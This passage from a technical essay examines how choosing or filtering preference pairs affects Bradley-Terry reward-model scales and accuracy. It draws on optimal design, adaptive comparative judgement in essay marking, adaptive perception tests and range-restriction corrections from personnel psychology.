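In the Bradley-Terry model, the information matrix weights each pair by p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one item beats the other, so the best design depends on the scores that the experiment is meant to estimate. Statisticians call such a design locally optimal. Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe (2019), in *The Semi-Algebraic Geometry of Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Model*, show that for four equally good items, the D-optimal design gives the six pairs equal shares. As the scores spread out, it uses five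 pairs, then four, then three. In their example, three pairs that link neighbours in a chain are enough once the scores are about 0, 1.5, 2.9 and 3.6. If the scores are very far apart, equal shares require twice as many comparisons as the chain for the same precision.

The D-optimal design leaves out the widest pairs only when moderate steps can replace them, and it aims to estimate all the score differences together, so it supports removing obvious pairs less than it seems to. Suppose three responses are equally spaced. By Kahle and colleagues' condition, the design omits the comparison between best and worst once their margin exceeds 2.1. But up to a margin of 3.3, comparing them directly estimates that distance better than going through the middle response, so a D-optimal design is not the best design for estimating the scale. At a margin of 3, for example, the variance is 22/n directly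 and 27/n in two steps.

Many designs avoid depending on unknown scores by assuming that all items are equally good. Nyarko (2019) explains in *Optimal 2^K Paired Comparison Designs for Third-Order Interactions* that this "indifference" assumption turns the problem into one for a linear model. The best pairs for estimating each attribute's separate effect then differ in every attribute shown. The assumption fixes p(1 − p) at 1/4, so the information about the scale would be D²/4 and would grow without limit as the margin D increases. A pair with a margin of 6 would appear to give 144 times as much information as a pair with a margin of 0.5, but it actually gives about 1.5 times as much. If all the responses were equal, every margin would be zero and there would be no scale to estimate.

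Röttger and colleagues used a simulation to measure how much less efficient a design with equal shares is than the D-optimal design. They drew scores for six items from a normal distribution, and each choice was among three of the items. An efficiency of 0.5 means that a design needs twice as many observations as the D-optimal one.

| Standard deviation of the scores | Efficiency of equal shares |
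|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.89 |
| 1.5 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.54 |

Equal shares work well when the items are similar. For 13 cricket teams in the Indian Premier League, whose estimated strengths differ by at most 1.4 in log-odds, an equal schedule would have had an efficiency of 0.99, compared with 0.78 for the actual schedule of 633 matches.

The usual way around the circularity is to work in stages. *Optimal one and two-stage designs for the logistic regression model* (1995), a Virginia Tech thesis, calls one-stage optimal designs unsatisfactory in practice because they are so sensitive to wrong guesses about the parameters. Kahle and colleagues likewise suggest running a small screening experiment to get approximate scores before choosing the design.

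If the goal is only to estimate the scale, choosing pairs based on a wrong guess of it requires more comparisons but is still practical. Suppose a developer chooses pairs with a margin of 2.4 according to a preliminary reward model. If that model's scale is half the true scale, the chosen pairs have true margins of 4.8, and the developer needs 2.4 times as many comparisons as with the ideal pairs. If its scale is twice the true scale, the true margins are 1.2, and the developer needs 1.7 times as many.

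Test developers face a related problem when they try out new questions. The chance of a correct answer rises with ability, and the steepness of that rise corresponds to the reward model's scale. Developers also have to estimate each question's difficulty, so they need examinees with abilities above and below that difficulty. *Optimal item calibration in the context of the Swedish Scholastic Aptitude Test* (2024) describes the optimal design for estimating both unknowns, which splits examinees equally between the ability levels at which 18% and 82% would answer correctly. These levels are closer together for questions with steeper curves, as *Sequential Estimation in Item Calibration with A Two-Stage Design* (2012) also describes.

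Assigning questions at random isn't much worse. In the Swedish paper, it took 12.8% more examinees to get similar information. But a random sample still includes people of widely different abilities, whereas filtering out obvious pairs removes one end of the range completely.

### When the remaining pairs do not connect

A filter can also cut off some responses from the rest. Consider a graph in which each response is a point and a line joins any two responses that were compared. The data can determine the distance between two responses' rewards only if a path connects them. If the graph has separate parts, the information matrix has a determinant of zero, and more comparisons within the parts won't determine the distance between them.

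Removing obvious pairs makes it more likely that the data won't show how far apart two groups of answers are. Suppose half the answers to a mathematics problem are correct and half are wrong, and judges nearly always prefer a correct one. A developer who drops the obvious pairs keeps only comparisons between two correct answers or two wrong ones. The data then show which correct answer has the clearest explanation, but not how much better a correct answer is than a wrong one.

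Shared features can reconnect the two groups, since a reward model may learn the value of a clear explanation from one and apply it to the other. But correctness never differs within a pair in the filtered data, so the data contain no information about its weight. The model's starting point, its other training data or a penalty on large weights would determine that weight instead.

A few remaining comparisons between two groups may not be enough to estimate the distance between them precisely. If 100 comparisons with a true margin of 3 join the groups, the estimated distance has a standard error of at least 0.47, even if the developer has a million comparisons within each group.

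### Active reward modeling

Active learning uses a model's current predictions to decide which examples people should label next. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) treats choosing preference pairs as this kind of sequential design problem. It warns that methods based on optimal design often rely on local approximations to the reward model.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply Fisher information to neural reward models. Such a model turns each response into a list of features, φ, and its last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of them. If the features are fixed, the information matrix for the weights is

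Σ (φ(A) − φ(B)) (φ(A) − φ(B))ᵀ p(1 − p),

where the sum runs over the chosen pairs and the current model supplies p. Multiplying the matrix on both sides by the vector of weights gives the sum of D² p(1 − p), which is the total information about the scale when everything else is known. The D-optimal method picks the set of pairs with the largest determinant. Checking every possible set would take too long, so Shen and colleagues estimate how much each pair contributes to the determinant and take the pairs that contribute most.

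They compared eight ways of choosing pairs, using responses from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and Anthropic's datasets on helpful and harmless behaviour. In each round, every method chose between 125 and 1,000 pairs from a pool of about 20,000. An existing reward model labelled the pairs in place of human judges, and they retrained their own model on all the labels collected so far. The D-optimal method and a variant that takes earlier data into account gave the best results and varied least between runs. Both beat entropy sampling, which picks the pairs with predicted preferences closest to 50%, and a method that picks the pairs with the widest predicted margins.

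So pairs near 50% were not the best choice even for learning the order of responses. But the experiments provide little evidence about the scale, because neither performance measure depends on it. One was the rank correlation between the learned scores and the labelling model's scores, and the other was the quality of the best of 500 responses. If the labelling model always chose the response it scored higher, the labels also contained no judge noise from which to learn a scale.

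Zhao and Jun got a different result with human labels from Anthropic's data. They trained only a linear layer on fixed features, in batches of 50 pairs. D-optimal selection did well early on but improved slowly after that, while picking the pairs closest to 50% started slowly and eventually came close to the best method, their own, which favours pairs whose estimated margin is small compared with its uncertainty. They measured only accuracy and the quality of the best of eight responses. The different result may come from the labels, the fixed features or the smaller batches.

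Shen and colleagues also tested the methods with comparisons between responses to different prompts. Ordinary preference data link such responses only through shared features, whereas these comparisons link them directly. They made nearly every method more efficient, and entropy sampling gained the most. This may be because responses with nearly equal scores often have similar features when they answer the same prompt, but can have very different features when they answer different prompts. The approach assumes that judges can tell whether a good answer to one question is better than a good answer to another. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that if the reward changes sharply from prompt to prompt, what a model learns from some prompts may not transfer to others.

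## What happened when tests and perception experiments compared only similar items?

Examiners who mark essays and psychologists who test hearing or sight have both tried concentrating on close comparisons. They usually choose each comparison based on the answers so far (adaptive selection), and in both fields the fitted differences came out too large.

### Adaptive comparative judgement

In comparative judgement, examiners assess work such as essays by comparing two pieces at a time and choosing the better one. The Bradley-Terry model turns their choices into a score for each piece. In adaptive comparative judgement, software uses earlier choices to pair pieces of similar estimated quality.

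Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, describes the first full trial, in which 28 judges assessed 357 design portfolios from 17 schools. The first round paired portfolios at random. The next three paired portfolios with the same number of wins, as in a Swiss chess tournament. After that, the software re-estimated every score after each round and looked for pairs whose scores were about 0.67 apart, so that the higher-scoring portfolio should win two times out of three. The judges made 3,416 comparisons, fewer than 6% of the possible pairs.

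At that distance, a margin of 0.67, a comparison gives about 90% of the maximum information about the difference between two portfolios. But by the formula in the previous section, it gives less than a quarter as much information about the scale as a comparison with a margin of 2.4.

### High reliability from random answers

Assessors judge the quality of such scores by their scale separation reliability. If V is the variance of the estimated scores and E is the average of their squared standard errors, then

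reliability = (V − E) / V.

Assessors interpret reliability as the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between the pieces. In the portfolio trial the scores had a standard deviation of almost 3 and a typical standard error of 0.67, so the reliability was 0.95, which is very high for a school examination. But this interpretation is valid only if the scale of the scores is right. If something doubles all the scores and leaves the standard errors unchanged, a reliability of 0.80 becomes 0.95.

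Tom Bramley, a researcher at the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, showed in 2015 that adaptive pairing can inflate reliability estimates. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) reports simulations that produced reliabilities above 0.8 even from random data. When judges answer at random, no piece is really better than another, so the correct reliability is zero. At a reliability of 0.8, the estimated scores are spread more than twice as widely as their standard errors.

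Random pairing is much safer in this respect. In *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment*, Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma (2022) simulated judgments of 50 equally good items in random pairs, and the average reliability was close to zero after only a few comparisons per item. But they warn that random pairing probably overestimates the variance of the scores with fewer than about 24 comparisons per item.

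Alastair Pollitt, who had helped develop the adaptive method, objected that Bramley's simulations were unrealistic. He used earlier adaptive studies to determine what a realistic spread of scores would be. Bramley and a colleague, Sylvia Vitello, called this circular because the spreads in those studies were the figures in doubt.

### The same essays, paired in different ways

Bramley and Vitello then ran the comparison with real examiners. They used 150 essays from a 2014 English examination for 16-year-olds. The essays were diary entries or blog posts of about 500 words, as *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking* describes. There were three sets of comparisons:

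- In the adaptive study, 18 judges compared each essay 14.4 times on average. The software moved gradually from random pairs to the pairs it rated most informative.
- In the random study, 16 other judges compared each essay 13.3 times on average.
- In the all-pairs study, judges from the adaptive study compared 20 of the essays with one another, for an average of 17 comparisons per essay.

The adaptive study gave a reliability of 0.97, which fell to 0.84 when Bramley and Vitello used the all-pairs comparisons to measure and remove the inflation of the scale. The random study gave 0.72. (*The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017), an earlier account of the work, reported 0.82 for the corrected figure and 0.70 for the random study.) Yet the scores from the random study agreed slightly better with the principal examiner's marks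 for the same essay and for a different one.

The spread of the scores explains most of the gap in reliability. Their standard deviation was 4.65 in the adaptive study, 1.77 in the random study and 1.52 when all the data were combined. If two essays are one standard deviation apart, 82% of judges should prefer the better one on the combined scale, compared with 99% on the adaptive scale. The published reliabilities imply similar standard errors, about 0.8 in the adaptive study and 0.9 in the random one. If the adaptive study had the same standard error but the random study's spread, its reliability would have been about 0.79 instead of 0.97.

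Differences between judges are unlikely to explain the threefold gap. The adaptive and random studies used different judges, and a more consistent group would produce larger margins, but the all-pairs comparisons came from the adaptive study's judges and still showed the inflation. The combined figure is also an imperfect benchmark because nearly half its data came from the adaptive study.

### Why honest votes produce inflated scores

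Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, reanalysed these data and worked out where the inflation comes from. They split the probability of all the results in an assessment into two factors:

(probability of each preference, given the pair) × (probability of each round's pairs, given earlier results).

Only the first factor depends on the true scores, because the software chooses pairs using only the earlier results. Maximum likelihood therefore gives the same estimates for the same votes, whether the pairing was random or adaptive. The filter's offset is zero because the software chooses each pair before anyone has judged it, so the chance of choosing it can't depend on the coming vote.

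Adaptive pairing changes which sets of votes are likely to occur, because it more often compares essays of almost equal quality, both strong and weak. When two such strong essays are compared, one has to win, and it then gets a very high score because it beat another strong essay. After enough comparisons between them, the wins would even out and the score would come back down. With 14 comparisons per essay, spread over many opponents, the wins often don't even out.

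Hamilton and Tawn confirmed this by simulating 100 items whose true scores had a standard deviation of 2. They used three distributions (normal, two-peaked and skewed) and 20 rounds of comparisons, and ran 1,000 simulated assessments for each combination. Under Swiss pairing, strong items tended to score too high and weak items too low, even though every simulated vote followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

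### Penalties and a bootstrap

An item that wins every comparison has no finite maximum-likelihood score, so analysts often add a penalty that pulls extreme scores inward. Hamilton and Tawn compared four:

- The ε-adjustment changes an item's number of wins, w out of m, to w + ε(1 − 2w/m). With ε = 0.3, an essay with 14 wins out of 14 counts as having 13.7. The largest comparative judgement platform, No More Marking, uses software with this penalty.
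- The dummy method gives every item a quarter of a win and a quarter of a loss against an imaginary average item.
- Firth's method adds half the logarithm of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix to the log-likelihood. This removes the main small-sample bias when the pairs are fixed in advance.
- The α-adjustment gives every item a small fraction of a win against every other item, including those it never met. The fractions add up to α wins and α losses per item.

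On the simulated data with random pairing, all four worked well. With Swiss pairing, only the α-adjustment brought the standard deviation close to the true value of 2. The essays gave a similar result:

| Method | Adaptive pairing | Random pairing | All data |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Bramley and Vitello reported | 4.65 | 1.77 | 1.52 |
| No penalty | 4.60 | – | 1.52 |
| Firth | 4.02 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
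| ε-adjustment, ε = 0.3 | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Dummy item | 2.59 | 1.56 | 1.43 |
| α-adjustment, α = 0.3 | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| α-adjustment, α = 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

The ε-adjustment fails because it acts on items with lopsided records, and adaptive pairing gives most items a record close to even. An essay with 7 wins out of 14 gets no correction, even if all its opponents have inflated scores. The α-adjustment still has an effect because it depends on the estimated distances between items.

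Hamilton and Tawn also offer a deeper reason why the α-adjustment works. Under adaptive pairing, two items that meet are probably close in quality. The adjustment favours scores that put items close together, and its shape resembles the probability that two items meet. The resemblance is suggestive, but the exact likelihood they derive contains no such term. The right strength for the adjustment is also uncertain. Bringing the adaptive spread for the essays into the range of the combined estimates required α = 0.5, but that value seems to shrink the random study's spread too much.

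Their preferred remedy is a bootstrap. The analyst estimates the scores, treats them as true, simulates new assessments with the same pairing rule, and estimates the scores again from each simulation. The average change from the original estimates to the new ones measures the bias, which the analyst subtracts from the original estimates. With 40 simulated assessments per correction, this brought the bias close to zero for every distribution and every starting penalty.

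The bootstrap works best if the first estimates are reasonable. Suppose adaptive pairing multiplies scores by 1.5. A true score of 2 becomes 3, and the simulations turn 3 into 4.5. Subtracting the difference of 1.5 from 3 leaves 1.5, which is below the true score. Hamilton and Tawn therefore recommend starting from the α-adjusted scores. They couldn't try the bootstrap on the essays because it needs the exact pairing rule, and the specification of the pairing software was unavailable. In the simulations, the votes followed the Bradley-Terry model, but real examiners' votes may not.

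### The reply from the method's defenders

The developers of adaptive comparative judgement eventually accepted the criticism, partly because they had run into the problem themselves. Kimbell describes a test by the software company Digital Assess in which two teams of judges assessed the same essays for the International Baccalaureate. The reliability was 0.95, but the two teams' results correlated at only 0.64. If 95% of the variance had reflected real differences that both teams could see, the correlation should have been close to 0.95. Two earlier studies of mathematics work had found higher correlations, 0.86 and 0.87, with reliabilities of about 0.9.

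Two members of the software team, Rangel-Smith and Lynch, then simulated assessments of 100 items with different degrees of adaptivity. They found that the reliability figure was inflated in the first ten rounds whatever the settings, and more so when judges could not discriminate well. With very discriminating judges, adaptive pairing could reach a given true reliability ten rounds earlier than random pairing. Their solution, published in 2018, was to keep paired items at least 1.5 to 2.5 apart, and to ignore the reliability figure until judges had completed 15 rounds at the smaller gap or 12 at the larger one. Comparisons at these gaps also give three to four times as much information about the scale as comparisons at a gap of 0.67.

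Bramley told Kimbell that a minimum gap of 1.5 with at least 15 rounds was sensible, but asked whether adaptivity was worth it when random pairing gives a secure result with somewhat more work. Kimbell answered that developers should adjust the amount of adaptivity instead of using it fully or not at all. A minimum gap still has a problem, because the software measures it on the estimated scale. If that scale is three times too large, a gap of 1.5 is really only 0.5.

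The software's current owner says in RM Compare's *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar*, an undated customer guide, that the inflation was real and that changes to the pairing algorithm have addressed it. The guide suggests planning for about 10 comparisons per item and adding more if reliability is still below 0.8. This is fewer than the 12 to 15 rounds in the 2018 solution, and it relies on the reliability figure to decide when to stop, at the stage when Rangel-Smith and Lynch found that figure least trustworthy. Even for random pairing, Crompvoets and colleagues recommend at least 41 comparisons per item.

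### Adaptive tests of perception

In a basic adaptive perception test, an observer says whether they noticed a faint signal. The experimenter makes the signal one step weaker after each yes and one step stronger after each no. The trials therefore cluster around the level the observer notices half the time, much as near-tied pairs cluster around an even split. The share of yes answers rises with signal strength, and the slope of that rise corresponds to a reward model's scale.

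The psychologist Christian Kaernbach showed in 2001 that slopes fitted to such data are too steep. He simulated 10,000 runs of each test design, using observers with a known slope. After 100 trials, the median estimate was about 10% too steep with large steps and 20% too steep with steps half that size. Shorter runs gave worse estimates, and with 50 trials and the smaller steps, a quarter of them were more than twice the true slope.

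Another procedure uses steps that shrink as the test goes on. The average estimated curve was almost exactly twice as steep as the true one, and the estimate was no more accurate after 30 trials than after 10. Other researchers had found that such tests estimate the curve's midpoint without bias, so a test can locate the curve correctly and still get its slope wrong.

Kaernbach used a modified test to show that the narrow range of signals did not cause the bias. The adaptive procedure still chose the signal levels, but the observer answered twice at each level. The first answer determined the next level, and only the second went into the fit. The trials still clustered around the midpoint, but the bias disappeared. At one step below the midpoint, the true share of yes answers was 33%. After ten trials, the ordinary adaptive test gave an average estimate of 23%. The second answers gave 30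 to 36%, depending on the assumptions used for levels that the test had not reached.

The cause is therefore the reuse of answers. Below the midpoint, a lucky yes sends the signal lower still, and the test soon climbs back through the same level and checks it again. A no sends the signal up towards the midpoint, and the test may never return. Later answers therefore dilute surprising answers more often than expected ones. For one or two trials at the same level, Kaernbach derives

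average estimate = p − (r₁ − r₀) × p(1 − p) / 2,

where p is the true share of yes answers, r₁ is the chance of a second trial after a yes and r₀ is the chance of one after a no. The bias is zero only if the two chances are equal.

Kaernbach doubted that multiplying by a correction factor could fix such data, because a factor that works for one step size and curve shape may not work for another. Hamilton and Tawn's bootstrap partly avoids this problem by simulating the actual procedure instead of applying the same factor to every procedure.

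### How far this carries over to reward models

The same arithmetic applies to preference labels. Suppose 1,000 pairs have a true margin of 1, and one judge votes on each. The better response wins 731 times. The developer doubts the other 269 votes and asks a second judge about those pairs, and the better response wins 197 of them.

If each pair gets its own estimate, the better response has 100% of the votes in 731 pairs, 50% in 197 and none in 72. The average is 83%, which corresponds to a margin of 1.58. If the developer pools all 1,269 votes, the better response has 928 of them, or 73%, and the margin is correct. The inflation therefore depends on how far the model pools evidence across pairs. (If the developer throws away the first vote whenever there is a second one, the better response wins 93% of the labels, and pooling no longer helps. That is a label-dependent filter.)

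The inflation from adaptive selection can vanish with enough data. In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) prove that a Bayesian Bradley-Terry model converges on the true scores even when earlier results determine which pairs are compared. They assume that the set of items is fixed, that votes follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that every pair continues to make up at least some minimum share of the comparisons. Including occasional random pairs can satisfy the last condition.

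Preference data do not meet these conditions, since new responses keep arriving and most appear in only one comparison. A reward model that had to learn a separate score for each response would probably show worse inflation than the essay study did. But reward models compute scores from shared features, so the number of comparisons per learned quantity is more relevant than the number per response. The adaptive essay study had 1,080 comparisons for 149 independent scores, or about seven per score. A reward model that learns only a last layer of 4,096 weights from 80,000 pairs has about 20 per weight, which should mean less inflation.

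The ratio can fall below one in the early rounds of active learning. Shen and colleagues used batches as small as 125 pairs, and Zhao and Jun used batches of 50. Inflation is most likely at this stage, and the inflated margins then influence which pairs are chosen next.

When training adjusts the whole network, the number of weights is a poor guide to how much the network pools information across pairs, because the weights don't act independently. The millions of tokens in the training texts are a poor guide too, since each pair adds only one preference label. A network that memorises individual pairs comes close to estimating each pair separately, while one that stops training earlier comes closer to pooling. *Skywork-Reward-V2* had a rule that resembles Kaernbach's retests. When the model gave one response a 73% chance of being better, the team fetched three similar pairs if the label agreed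 and up to eight if it didn't. If a model fitted each such group separately, the average estimate would be 76% instead of 73%, so this rule alone would inflate the margins only modestly.

The essay results also suggest that a penalty chosen for random pairs may be too weak for adaptively selected ones. The same ε-adjustment gave a spread of 1.56 under random pairing and 3.76 under adaptive pairing.

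This inflation does not arise when a developer removes obvious pairs using a model that never trained on those pairs' labels. The closest parallel is Kaernbach's modified test, which used similar items and fresh answers and produced the right slope. The inflation can arise when a developer lets the current reward model choose pairs and then retrains it on the labels that shaped its choices. Fresh labels would not fix the separate problem that Du and colleagues describe, in which a new mix of pairs upsets the balance of a biased judge's errors.

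Neither Shen and colleagues nor Zhao and Jun measured margins, so their experiments can't show how large the inflation is in practice. Bramley's question of whether adaptive selection is worthwhile also applies to language models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested a rule that selects pairs for DPO first by the language model's uncertainty and then by the reward margin. The rule had trouble outperforming random selection with the same budget.

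## Why can accuracy change when the scale does not?

Most experiments on choosing pairs report a reward model's accuracy, which depends on the test pairs as well as the model. If a developer filters the test data along with the training data, accuracy can change by many percentage points while the scale stays at 1. Psychologists who study hiring tests call this problem range restriction.

### Range restriction

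Suppose an employer hires the applicants with the highest test scores and later wants to know how well the test predicts job performance. Only the people it hired have performance ratings. Their test scores vary less than those of all the applicants, which lowers the correlation between score and performance.

Suppose test scores and job performance both have a standard deviation of 10 among all applicants, with a correlation of 0.60. The regression slope is 0.6, so ten more points on the test go with six more points of performance on average. People with the same test score still differ in performance, with a standard deviation of 8. If hiring halves the standard deviation of test scores to 5, the slope is still 0.6 and performance at a given test score still has a standard deviation of 8. But differences in test score now account for a standard deviation in performance of only 3 instead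 of 6, so the correlation falls to 3 / √(3² + 8²), or 0.35.

The usual remedy is a formula that Karl Pearson derived in 1903 and that psychologists now call Thorndike's Case 2:

corrected correlation = r u / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

Here r is the correlation among the people hired, and u is the standard deviation of test scores among all applicants divided by the standard deviation among the people hired. With r = 0.35 and u = 2, the formula gives 0.60 again.

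The US Army Air Forces could observe the effect directly because in 1943 they recruited 1,311 men for pilot training without regard to their aptitude scores, partly to check the assumptions behind such corrections (DuBois, 1947, *The Classification Program*). The men's service records omitted the scores, so the training schools could not take the scores into account. Thorndike (1947), in *Problems and Techniques*, compared the whole group with the roughly 13% who would have met the admission standards in force at the end of the war. The correlation between the main pilot aptitude score and graduation was 0.64 in the whole group and 0.18 among the qualified men. For a test of mechanical principles, it fell from 0.44 to 0.03.

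The higher standard cut the spread of the aptitude score to about a third of its original size, according to the distribution of scores in DuBois. Applying the formula in reverse to the correlation of 0.64 predicts a correlation of about 0.27 among the qualified men. The observed correlation was lower, at 0.18, but the qualified group was small enough that chance could explain the difference.

Someone who saw only the qualified men would have thought the mechanical test worthless. The psychologist Cyril Burt, cited in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an examination by how well it predicts the order of merit among the people it has already selected.

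### Removing the middle

Some researchers do the opposite and study only the extremes. In 1900, Alfred Binet compared the five children he considered most intelligent in a class of 32 with the six he considered least intelligent. *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach* (Preacher, Rucker and colleagues, 2005) examines how such designs affect results.

If the employer in the example could study only the top and bottom quarters of applicants, the spread of their test scores would be 13.6 instead of 10. The slope would stay the same and the correlation would rise:

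| People studied | Spread of test scores | Slope | Noise | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 10 | 0.6 | 8 | 0.60 |
| Group with half the spread | 5 | 0.6 | 8 | 0.35 |
| Top and bottom quarters | 13.6 | 0.6 | 8 | 0.71 |

Thorndike's formula also applies here, with u below 1. Preacher (2015) notes that the inflation is largest for correlations near 0.5. Preacher and colleagues had never seen a recent study apply the correction to extreme groups. They recommend reporting the raw slope instead of the correlation.

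They tolerate the design only because it lets a researcher detect a relationship with fewer people, chosen from the extremes, when measuring the outcome is expensive. This advantage disappears if the researcher measures everyone and then discards the middle. Meta was in this situation with Llama 3, since it had already collected the "slightly better" labels that it discarded.

Discarding the middle also makes measurements look more reliable. Preacher and colleagues give the example of a 15-question test with a reliability of 0.81 in the whole population. The same questions have a reliability of 0.42 in the middle half of the population, 0.35 in either outer quarter, and 0.88 in the two outer quarters combined. Combining the extremes widens the real differences between people without adding measurement error. The same effect probably contributed to the rise in kappa when Nvidia dropped the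 HelpSteer2 pairs that averaged zero.

Using only the extremes can also hide a curved relationship. With just two groups, far apart, a straight line through their averages fits as well as any curve through them.

### Accuracy depends on the mix of pairs

For a reward model, pairwise accuracy behaves like the correlation and the margin like the slope. When a model ranks a pair correctly, its chance of agreeing with a randomly chosen judge equals the share of judges who prefer the better response. Even a model with perfect scores therefore predicts only 62% of votes correctly at a true margin of 0.5, and 95% at a margin of 3.

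If half the test pairs have a true margin of 0.5 and half have one of 3, the perfect model is 79% accurate. Removing the easy pairs, with a margin of 3, lowers its accuracy to 62%, and removing the near-tied pairs, with a margin of 0.5, raises it to 95%. Its scores do not change, and its scale is 1 in all three cases.

Real filters could have this kind of effect. The Llama 2 reward model was less accurate on each weaker grade of preference. If the four grades were equally common, its overall accuracy would be 66%. Testing it only on the two strongest grades, the ones Meta kept a year later, would raise that to 74% without any change to the model.

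The mix of pairs can also decide which of two models looks better. Suppose model 1 ranks every obvious pair correctly but only 70% of near-tied pairs, while model 2 ranks 95% of obvious pairs and 90% of near-tied pairs correctly. Their accuracies on individual votes would be:

| Share of obvious pairs in the test set | Model 1 | Model 2 | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 63% | 66% |
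| 50% | 75% | 75% | 79% |
| 90% | 91% | 88% | 92% |

Accuracies from differently filtered test sets are therefore not comparable, and changing the mix of comparisons affects some models more than others. On the last test set, model 1's accuracy is within a percentage point of 100%, although it gets nearly a third of the close comparisons wrong.

Accuracy also depends on how many votes determine each test label. If each label is the majority vote of five judges instead of a single vote, the perfect model's accuracy rises from 62% to 72% at a margin of 0.5, and from 79% to 86% on the half-and-half test set. A developer who compared a five-vote accuracy with a single-vote accuracy could mistake the effect of cleaner labels for a better model.

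*TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences between AI-generated graphic designs, reports explicit ceilings on accuracy for this reason. Five designers judged each pair, and the first ceiling is the average share who sided with the majority, 74.1%. The second is 76.7%, the accuracy of a model that gets every decisive pair right and guesses on the ambiguous ones. *TASTE* treats any accuracy above 78% as suspect and recommends reporting accuracy separately for each level of agreement.

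That is good advice, but the first ceiling is less informative than it looks because it depends on the size of the panel as well as on how much the designers agree. Each designer's vote counts towards the majority it is compared with, so even five people voting at random would side with their majority 69% of the time.

Accuracy does not depend on the scale, whatever the test set. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) considers reward models that only pick a winner for each pair. If 73% of people prefer A, such a model represents their preferences with a squared error of at least 0.27², or 0.07, even when it always picks the majority's choice. A Bradley-Terry model with the correct margin has the same accuracy without this error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats accuracy and calibration as separate checks on a reward model.

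### What the correction requires

Thorndike's formula assumes a linear relationship, equal noise across the range and a known selection variable. Preference data usually lack all three, so the formula can't reliably convert accuracy on a filtered test set into accuracy on an unfiltered one.

The first requirement is that the average outcome rises in a straight line with the score. A response's share of votes follows an S-shaped curve instead. Raising the true margin from 0 to 0.5 adds 12 percentage points to the better response's share, while raising it from 3 to 3.5 adds only 2.

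The formula also assumes that outcomes vary equally around the line at every score, but the variance of a single vote, p(1 − p), is five times as large at a margin of 0.5 as at a margin of 3.

The half-and-half example shows how much these two failures matter. If a vote for the first response counts as 1 and a vote for the second as −1, with the responses in random order, the correlation between true margin and vote is 0.66 over all the pairs. The correlation is 0.24 in the near-tied half and 0.91 in the obvious half. The formula corrects these to 0.74 and 0.84, which are both too high. A logistic curve fitted to either half has the right slope and correctly predicts 79% accuracy on the full set.

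*A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* (Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues, 2016) uses the logistic curve in this way for hiring tests with a yes-or-no outcome. Pfaffel and colleagues fit the curve to the people hired, use it to fill in plausible outcomes for everyone else, and compute the correlation from the completed data. In their simulations, this method was more accurate than Thorndike's formulas.

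The Army Air Forces adopted a similar method late in the war. For each aptitude score, their statisticians converted the share of men who passed into a position on the normal curve, then fitted a straight line to those positions. Across 20 classes with about 137,000 trainee pilots, the median correlation was 0.41 before correction, 0.52 with the standard formula and 0.50 with the fitted line. In individual classes, however, the two methods differed by up to 0.07.

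Selection can also change the noise itself. Thorndike suspected this happened in pilot training. The schools were under pressure to fail a fixed share of trainees, so as entrants improved, failure probably depended more on things other than flying ability. Similarly, if a developer filters pairs before people label them, judges who see only near-ties and have to pick a winner each time may start to rely on length or formatting. The true margins would then differ from those the same judges would produce in a mixed batch, and no formula based on the spread of the pairs could correct for that.

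### When the selection variable is unknown

Gross and Fleischman explain in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated* that the third requirement is that selection depends only on the score in question. The researcher also has to know how widely that score varied before selection. Personnel psychologists have often guessed this variation, with large consequences.

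*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) shows that selecting people on a test can reduce the spread of their test scores more than selecting a smaller share of them on a correlated measure. If an employer hires the top half of applicants on a test, the standard deviation of their scores falls to 0.60 of its original value, so u is 1.67. If the employer instead hires the top 30% on another measure that has a correlation of 0.5 with the test, the standard deviation falls only to 0.90 of its original value, and u is 1.11.

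Most studies of hiring tests resemble the second case, because researchers give a new test to existing employees whom the employer chose in some other way. But analysts took u from the minority of studies in which the employer had hired people by their test scores, and applied it to all the studies. One European analysis had an estimate of u for only 20 of its 120 studies. Applying those estimates to all 120, and also correcting for unreliable performance ratings, raised the average correlation between cognitive ability and job performance from 0.29 to 0.62. Sackett and colleagues lowered the most widely cited figure for cognitive ability from 0.51 to 0.31. Some personnel psychologists dispute the new figure, partly because it includes no correction for range restriction.

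Developers of reward models face the same difficulty because they never observe a pair's true margin. They filter on a substitute, such as a strength grade, the agreement between annotators or another model's scores. The less closely the substitute tracks the true margin, the less the filter narrows the range of margins, so a developer who drops half the pairs as "obvious" may still have many obvious pairs left.

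Some signals of preference strength are much better than others. *ResponseRank* (2025) tested several by training reward models on a dataset with four annotations per pair. Using agreement between annotators improved accuracy on RewardBench by three percentage points over an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, but response time was not a useful signal. Filtering that dataset by response time would therefore probably change the mix of margins very little, however many pairs the filter removed.

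Filters that depend on the labels violate the third requirement because they select on the outcome. They can change the slope as well as the accuracy. If they do, correcting for the range of margins would address the wrong problem.

### Why margins need no such correction

A correlation measures the effect of a score relative to the total variation in the outcome, part of which comes from the spread of the scores. A Bradley-Terry margin is measured in units of judge noise and does not depend on the other pairs in the dataset.

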